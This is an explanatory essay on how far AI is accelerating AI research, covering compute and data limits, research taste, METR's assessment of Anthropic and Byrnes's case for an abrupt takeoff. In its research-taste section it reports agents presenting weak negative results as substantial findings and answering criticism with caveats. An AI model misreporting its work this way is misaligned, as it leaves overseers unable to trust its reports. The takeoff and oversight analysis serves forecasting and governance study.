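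They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated that switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023 training runs. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text, which also helps more at larger scales, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. In total, they could explain a 3,360-fold improvement, well short of 22,000-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

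One invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. Suppose a new design is 8 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10¹⁶ operations, and that its advantage doubles whenever the run gets ten times larger. In a run of 10²² operations, it is 512 times as efficient. A company that scaled up from the smaller run to the larger would measure a 64-fold improvement relative to the old design without inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which a series of models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

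Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, in which this kind of progress stops until more chips arrive, has a simple formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an AI model's capability is proportional to the lower of two numbers, one for the quality of its algorithms and one for its training computation. If computation is fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing.

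The finding also affects estimates of r. If efficiency at small scale grows only 1.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues report from this research, while research effort triples, r is about 0.4. The finding also weakens Davidson's case for small experiments, because a method that works very well at full scale may look mediocre in a small test, and researchers with few chips might discard it.

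However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments don't cover training data or reinforcement learning, and the analysis stops at 2023.

Researchers who expected no more chips might also turn to methods that suit small models. Cunningham and colleagues say academic laboratories already do this to some extent. So a freeze on hardware would probably slow algorithmic progress, but the historical figures can't show by how much.

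### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also wanted studies of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and of how much progress comes from better data. They acknowledged that the hardest experiment, testing methods at frontier scale, requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

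No laboratory seems to have published the randomised experiment. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the things they would like companies to do. They suggest varying the amount of AI labour, which would be cheaper than varying human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

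The survey would be easy to run but hard to interpret. With equal weights, doubling the staff raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 40% if it is 0.83 and by 41% if it is 1. A manager would therefore have to tell 40% from 41% to distinguish a 32-fold ceiling on research effort from no ceiling. The results for different values of σ are much further apart with ten times the labour, so an experiment should vary labour by at least that much. A laboratory could not hire enough people for this, but it could run ten times as many AI agents on some projects as on others.

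The other two proposals have made more progress. Gundlach and colleagues' work is a small version of the scaling study. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* describes a similarly small experiment that uses the open model recipes published each year from 2019 to 2025 to separate the effects of data and model improvements.

### Chips, power and money

The supply of chips is growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. The industry's capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic changes to the economy.

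The leading laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the total supply of chips for a while, because most AI computing power probably goes to other uses and the laboratories can take a larger share of it. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Once the laboratories have most of the existing chips, their growth will depend on new factories and data centres.

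Electricity supply and political opposition could slow that construction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, American developers have cancelled data-centre projects worth $85 billion over the past three years. That is less than a tenth of what the industry now invests in one year, so opposition has not yet reduced total investment much, though it may when companies need many more sites.

Until now, laboratories have increased their staff and computing power together, so they have had little need to find out how well one can replace the other (σ). If chip supply starts to grow more slowly just as AI makes research labour plentiful, σ will matter much more.

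## Data, judgement and checking as limits

Even with unlimited chips, an AI research team would need training data, the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments and a way to tell which results are right. People still supply much of each, and a laboratory can't copy its best people the way it copies software.

### Data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which is far stronger than Meta's Llama 2 although, he says, their designs are practically identical. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

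If Millidge is right, the self-improvement loop depends on data that clever algorithms don't directly provide. Developers pay doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers. They also pay for reinforcement-learning environments, such as exact copies of popular websites, where a model can practise and receive a score. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive.

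He offered little evidence, but suggested testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports the small experiment that did roughly this with open model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while better models cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the improvements cut it only about 15-fold in six years, whereas the common estimate of threefold progress a year would imply 729-fold. The experiment therefore supports Millidge's view that data contributed more than model design, but leaves most of the estimated progress unexplained.

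Some of the missing progress may appear only in larger runs, as with the transformer. The biggest models in the experiment took 10¹⁹ operations to train. Careful filtering probably helps small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Better designs also make very large runs possible, a benefit that a small test can't measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers two explanations, better data and algorithms whose benefits grow with scale, but expresses doubt that either fully accounts for the missing progress.

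AI could do some of the data work itself. Ryan Greenblatt points out that many past improvements came from changing the data, training a model and looking at its score, and that automated researchers could do the same. In mathematics and programming, models can also write new problems and keep only those whose answers a program can check.

It's harder to see how this would work for skills that nobody has written down. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He expects that collecting enough data would take months, and that the first attempt to train on it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading laboratories, says the work depends heavily on scarce experts. To teach a model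 to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, he needs people who are very good at writing them.

Tom Davidson replies that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so it must be possible to learn from far less data than today's models use. A model that learned this efficiently might need only a few real-world examples to confirm that its skills carried over from simulations. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding such a breakthrough.

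The teenager's efficient learning is good evidence that a shortage of data won't permanently limit AI. Until somebody discovers how to make AI learn that efficiently, scarce experts and slow feedback will probably hold back progress in most fields. In mathematics and programming, where models can make their own data, chips are again the main constraint, because generating and testing the data takes computing power.

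### Research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Taste is hard to test because a good idea can fail through bad programming. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by having models predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. Asking experts to rate ideas is simpler but can mislead. *rTaste* (2026) cites a study in which experts found ideas from language models more novel than human ones, and a follow-up in which the models' advantage disappeared after researchers carried out the ideas.

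Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and further credits for chips. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

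The agents' first ideas were much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small synthetic or hand-assembled datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they had more than half of their model budget left at the end. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats, although the study needed to be redesigned.

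Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, but they didn't give the grades. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced nearly all the same failings, so a poor scaffold probably didn't cause them. Developers have since released stronger models.

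Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more favourable result. Anthropic took early-2026 sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025.

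The sample contains only moments when the human choice turned out badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A much weaker player could often improve on the moves that lost grandmasters a game. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments, although with 129 cases each figure could easily be off by eight points.

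It is also much easier to choose a good next step in an investigation a person has set up than to notice on the second day of a six-day project that the whole plan is wrong. Claude could therefore win most of these comparisons and still fail at the projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal compares models with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Models and experts work under the same conditions, and the same separate coding agent carries out their experiments. The test has eight problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on one chip. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months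 since December 2025. Better design and interpretation could therefore do a lot to relieve a shortage of computing power for experiments.

But the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but their best results improve far more slowly. The tasks also give quick feedback, and somebody has already chosen the problem.

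Models seem weaker at deciding what to try in a whole field. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models found the general directions of those papers but rarely their concrete approaches. A proposal can be good without resembling a published paper, but experts in a blind review thought the AI proposals less likely to succeed than the real papers. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

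Weak judgement in AI slows the loop but does not cap it, as long as people can choose the problems and abandon the dead ends. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, so researchers could concentrate on setting directions and leave the rest to Claude. Progress would then depend on how many projects each person can direct well. A laboratory with no human researchers would need AI with the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

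### The apple-picking model

AI can make real improvements to AI without being able to replace the researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the low apples, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all:

share of apples left = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on the person and the robot, and h and a are how fast each finds apples for the money. The first term is the low apples that remain, and the second is the high ones.

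Suppose that a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them low. For every $1,000, the robot picks half of the remaining low apples, and the person picks a tenth of all the remaining apples. Working alone, they would pick:

| Money spent | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 |
| $3,000 | 35 | 27 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 |

The robot does twice as well as the person at first but never gets past 40. A second robot wouldn't help much, because it would be picking from the same apples. If the owner can hire both, the best plan is to spend about $2,000 on the robot and everything after that on the person. The robot gives a one-time gain, and afterwards the person still picks a tenth of what remains for every $1,000.

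Some evidence supports this pattern. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an AI agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. These were mostly adjustments to settings, and together they made training roughly 11% more efficient. In the NanoGPT speed contest, a human invention called Muon cut the training time by 21%, and several large models have since used it. Two of the AI contributions to the same contest saved about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty collected these examples by April 2026, so stronger models may achieve larger gains.

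A taller robot can pick the next layer of apples. The loop sustains itself if each layer helps to build a robot that reaches an even thicker layer. Suppose every apple makes the next robot a centimetre taller. If a robot gains 10 centimetres of reach and finds 12 new apples there, the next robot gains 12 centimetres, and growth speeds up for as long as the apples stay that dense. If it finds only eight, and the apples stay that sparse, the next gains are 8 and then 6.4 centimetres, and all the gains together never exceed 50 centimetres.

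So the loop as a whole may have no cap, even though each generation of agents does. Nobody knows how many easy improvements remain in AI research. The model also leaves out the easy work that human discoveries can create, as when somebody invents a new design and agents then tune its settings. People and agents together would then get further than the example suggests.

### Checking

AI can now produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The study covered 196,212 of them from 802 developers. Output barely changed when the company set the target. It rose by about 12% when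 a developer started using AI, kept rising with practice and had nearly doubled by the tenth month.

By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, although faults that nobody noticed wouldn't show up in that figure. The company doesn't develop frontier models, and the number of pull requests is a rough measure of useful work.

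Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The typical rate was eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. For "fleet operators", who seem to be people running many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

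Checking takes a lot of work for machines too. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that agents used to improve themselves while working through a series of programming tasks. In three methods that rewrite an agent's skills or scaffold, 75% to 94% of these tokens went on testing the old and new versions. On one series, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already kept, compared with 182 million to do the tasks.

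Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a much simpler one, in which the agent keeps a short page of notes on its failures and never tests whether the notes help. The simpler method was at least as accurate as all three and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens in total. However, no series had more than 89 tasks, which left little opportunity for an improvement to save as many tokens as it took to find. On one series, a method called Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens on the tasks than the note-taking agent did, but used 578 million to find its improvements. If it had then stopped searching and the saving had continued, it would have made up the difference after about 1,700 tasks. A company that runs an agent millions of times could easily reach that number.

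Testing a program is also much easier than checking a research conclusion. *rTaste* cites evidence that language models are strongly biased towards approval when asked to judge whether research proposals are sound. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot service.

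Checking would cap the speed of progress only if people insisted on doing it all themselves. By Amdahl's law, if human review took a fifth of a project's time, AI could make the project at most five times faster. The company described by He and colleagues avoided this limit by letting machines do more of the reviewing, and an AI laboratory racing its competitors would be tempted to do the same. Progress would then depend on how good the automated checks were. Where they were poor, the laboratory might build months of further research on a mistake before anyone noticed.

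## How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI has sped up research in at least one laboratory, despite limits on computing power, judgement and checking. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the change. This is the most thorough outside estimate so far, but it covers only one company, which withheld most of the evidence behind it.

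### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training computation, and how much Anthropic spent running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

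METR had reasons to doubt that it would find a large acceleration: research tends to get harder, and much of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, so other inputs would have to grow enormously to double the pace. After seeing the data, most of the team concluded that Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagree.

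The main evidence that METR could publish is a benchmark index, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the models gain nearly as much in one year as they used to gain in two.

METR's figure depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated unreleased models by when most of Anthropic's staff got access, which put them on the same timeline as public ones. A few weeks earlier, the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher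 because it includes newer models.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter that, with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer models' scores keep rising along the steeper line, which makes a lasting increase in the rate more plausible.

### How firm the 1.9 is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions used to turn test results into a score. One assumption is about how task difficulty is distributed, which determines how much a given improvement counts.

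Suppose an early model raises one benchmark score from 50% to 73%, and a later model raises another from 90% to 95%. The later improvement is three-quarters as large as the earlier one if the difficulties of the benchmark tasks follow a logistic curve, but about three-fifths as large if they follow a normal curve. The two curves look very similar on a graph, but the choice between them changes how fast progress appears to be speeding up.

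When METR tried other assumptions of this kind, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's judgement that the pace has doubled therefore relies heavily on its other evidence, much of which isn't public.

The speed-up may also be overstated because METR has some reasons to think that Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025. If the normal pace was 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise to 19 would be a 1.6-fold speed-up rather than a 1.9-fold one.

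Benchmarks may also exaggerate how useful the models have become, because their tasks are easy to check. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written bug fixes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. But this would distort the speed-up only if the gap between passing a test and doing useful work has widened. METR also found cases where the index had understated the growth in real-world effects, so the error could be in either direction.

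### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so bigger training runs can't explain the acceleration. Other causes, including ones unrelated to AI, probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR thought AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although this is a subjective estimate and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

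The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not of all its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have been 1.2 without that contribution. The additional AI help therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the same 80% share, this factor would be 1.2 if the pace rose to 1.3, and 2.1 if it rose to 3.

AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas. METR saw no highly significant contribution to the most important stages of training that AI had made entirely by itself. Staff described early signs of more autonomous work, which METR expects to play a larger role soon.

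METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training computation or computing power for experiments. This is evidence against the strongest versions of the argument that a shortage of chips will soon stall research, since Anthropic's staff were presumably already testing far more ideas than before. But Anthropic was still adding chips, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its current view.

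### The redactions

In return for access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where information was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it, but not what the information was. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

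Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other laboratories "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a serious one for anyone who thinks AI is progressing too quickly. It is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

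METR has some independence from the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let legislators see the full evidence without revealing it to competitors.

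### The critics on rigour and spending

Hyperdimensional describes two criticisms, both made in a personal capacity by employees of rival companies. David Holtz of OpenAI thought the public report lacked empirical rigour. His criticism is fair, and the problem is largely a result of the redactions. Readers can check the arithmetic behind 1.9, but not why METR preferred it to 1.1 or where the 80% comes from.

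Séb Krier of Google DeepMind observed that Anthropic's spending on computing seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If so, the company's progress may simply come from spending more. METR's finding about training computation partly answers this point. Training computation was already growing at the same rate and raising scores before October 2025, so its growth can explain why the models improve but not why they now improve faster.

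Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, points out that laboratories have also enormously increased the computing they use to run models, which their coding agents, synthetic data and automated analysis all depend on. This objection is compatible with METR's explanation, because laboratories get more help from AI by running more agents. But it suggests that the help depends on spending as well as on better models. If the speed-up requires spending on computing to keep multiplying, it will last only as long as Anthropic can pay, and a poorer laboratory with the same models would not get the same benefit.

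### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report a far bigger effect than METR does. Their answers have risen quickly with each generation of models:

| Model | Who answered | Reported productivity, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Heavy users | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4 times (median) |
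| Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Staff, in informal polls | About 6 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff, in informal polls | About 12 times (mean) |

The first row comes from figures discussed in *wunan's Shortform*, and the second from Anthropic. Staff answered the October polls by clicking an emoji on Slack, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. The questions and respondents also changed from row to row, so the table can't show a precise trend.

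Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold rise in productivity would not make models improve twelve times as fast, because researchers also need chips. Economists model this trade-off with a production function. If labour and computing have equal weight in it, 12 times as much labour on the same chips raises research effort 1.8-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 3.5-fold when it is 1. The polls and METR's estimate can therefore both be roughly right.

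But the answers are probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter way to interpret the earlier figure of four. Under this interpretation, Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee get four hours of work done in each hour, meetings and thinking included, without any AI. The post considers this very unlikely. Its version on the discussion site LessWrong gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. With labour and chips weighted equally, 1.55 times as much labour on the same chips would raise research effort only about 1.2-fold.

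People can overestimate their own productivity in several ways. They may count the time AI saved on a task they would never have attempted without it. They may also remember the hour AI saved writing a program better than the afternoon they spent finding its mistakes. METR (2026) tried to distinguish some of these effects with a survey that asked separately about speed and the value of the work. A developer who finishes three times as many minor tools is much faster, but may not have produced three times as much value.

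### The 2025 trial and its follow-up

The best-known evidence against self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025) in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

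The trial used models from early 2025 and programmers who knew their projects so well that they had little need for help. It therefore doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, though it is often cited that way, and it is almost no evidence of how much AI helps Anthropic in late 2026. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

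METR repeated the experiment later in 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to the new data. This time AI seemed to save time. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both results were also compatible with no effect.

The follow-up probably understated the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI likely helps most with those tasks. Some would not take part if it meant working without AI half the time. METR therefore regarded the new data as unreliable and thought the true speed-up was larger. This kind of trial gets harder to run as people come to depend on AI, which is one reason the debate now relies so much on surveys and company data.

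### Shares of code

Companies report that AI writes a high share of their code, but it is hard to tell from these figures how much AI speeds up research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and Alphabet says AI generates half of Google's new code. A high share can mean that AI has replaced a lot of typing, that people now write more code than they need, or that AI does work nobody would have done before.

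The quantity of code is a little more informative than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this increase is almost certainly larger than the true gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the figure implies for research as a whole. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, assumes that each line is as useful as before and then applies several standard economic models. All of them give an uplift above two. One common way to combine two kinds of work is:

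output = C^a × W^(1−a)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a, where a is the share of their time that researchers used to spend on coding. A researcher who used to spend half the time coding would get 2.8 times as much done. One who spent a third of it coding would get twice as much done, and one who spent a fifth would get only 1.5 times as much done.

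The answer depends on how researchers spent their time, and even more on the quality of the extra code. If half of that code were useless, C would rise only fourfold, and the researcher who used to spend a third of the time coding would gain a factor of 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

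### Research led by AI

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", though still under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on how a model rates the work of related models.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The recent rate can't continue for long, because Claude's 26% share of the work would exceed 100% after two doublings. A forecast depends on the shape of the curve as it nears 100%, and six months of data provide little evidence about that. If Claude has taken over the easiest quarter of the work, as the apple-picking model of research suggests, the next quarter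 may take much longer.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. Agents that need this much help can still be useful, especially if a laboratory can run thousands of them, but each one takes up some of a researcher's time.

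OpenAI hopes to have a system that can do the job of an AI researcher by March 2028. In September, the writer Ramez Naam questioned whether an intelligence explosion was visible at all, and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, benchmark scores can rise quickly while the ability to solve a laboratory's own problems barely changes. This is consistent with agents' poor results when they must judge for themselves which research is worth doing. However, METR's conclusion about Anthropic could hold even if agents can't solve such problems alone. Researchers who can test five ideas in the time one used to take may find better methods even if all the good ideas are their own.

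### Company thresholds

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Until autumn 2026, the public had to rely on the company's own statement that it had not reached this threshold.

In February, Anthropic supported its position partly with a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and its own research had shown how badly calibrated such answers can be. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

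Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded overall, according to KSL, that the public version understated the acceleration.

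In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it looked as though the company had already met it.

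The disagreement is partly about definitions. METR's central figures put Anthropic slightly below the threshold, at about 1.7, if the threshold is a doubling due to AI alone, and roughly at it if the threshold is a doubling of the overall pace. In both cases the plausible range extends well above and below the threshold, so a rule that depends on a precise factor of two will let a company choose its answer for quite a long time.

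McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands under the policy. The report would be most useful if it included evidence that distinguishes a speed-up of 1.1 from one of 2.9, but Anthropic may think that evidence would help its competitors.

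## How the route and openness change the prospect of a takeoff

Anthropic's acceleration happened on the scaling route, where only a few companies can afford to compete. Large data centres are hard to hide, and each new generation of models requires a long training run. A takeoff on this route could still be fast, but it would probably start in a company that governments already know about.

A much more efficient algorithm would remove most of these limits, because the chips to run it already exist.

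### Byrnes's argument for an abrupt takeoff

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects somebody to find such an algorithm, probably in 5 to 25 years. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he bases his argument on the human cortex, which he regards as a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. He thinks language models lack it and will never reach superintelligence.

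He guesses that human-level AI at human speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for the largest language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so training the new system would take about 2 × 10²², less than contributors used to train Pluralis-8B over the internet.

The more contentious claim is Byrnes's estimate that 0 to 30 person-years of work would remain after the first impressive result. Byrnes argues that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, much as AlphaZero did with chess. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then take it past human level by making it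 larger and faster and running more copies.

Byrnes thinks this last stretch would take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run covered all of it. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that the takeoff would be abrupt even if AI did none of the research. Recursive self-improvement would shorten it further.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when the world has far more chips than a new algorithm needs. If a company owns a million chips and each copy of its best AI researcher needs ten, the company can run 100,000 copies. A new algorithm that does the same work with a hundredth of the computing power would let it run ten million copies on the same chips. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs almost as soon as the first one exists.

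Companies that scale up language models are adding to this overhang, because their data centres could also run whatever replaces those models. A pause on large training runs would add to it too if factories kept making chips.

Nobody knows how many chips one copy would need. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that arithmetic is the wrong measure, because the brain's advantage lies in moving signals across a vast number of connections. The commenter cites an estimate from OpenAI's o3 model, whose working they had not checked, that one brain is worth about 5,000 graphics chips by that measure. At 5,000 chips per copy, a million chips would run only 200 copies.

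### Replies to Byrnes

In the most detailed reply under the essay, a commenter argues that a new method will work badly before it works well. The commenter expects somebody to use an early version on a huge cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the early version with a language model, so it might first appear as one more improvement to an existing product. The commenter estimates that even in Go, reaching a level far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching a skilled human's level.

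Byrnes answers that imitating people would hinder a brain-like learner. He also thinks an early version would attract little attention if language models could already do everything it did.

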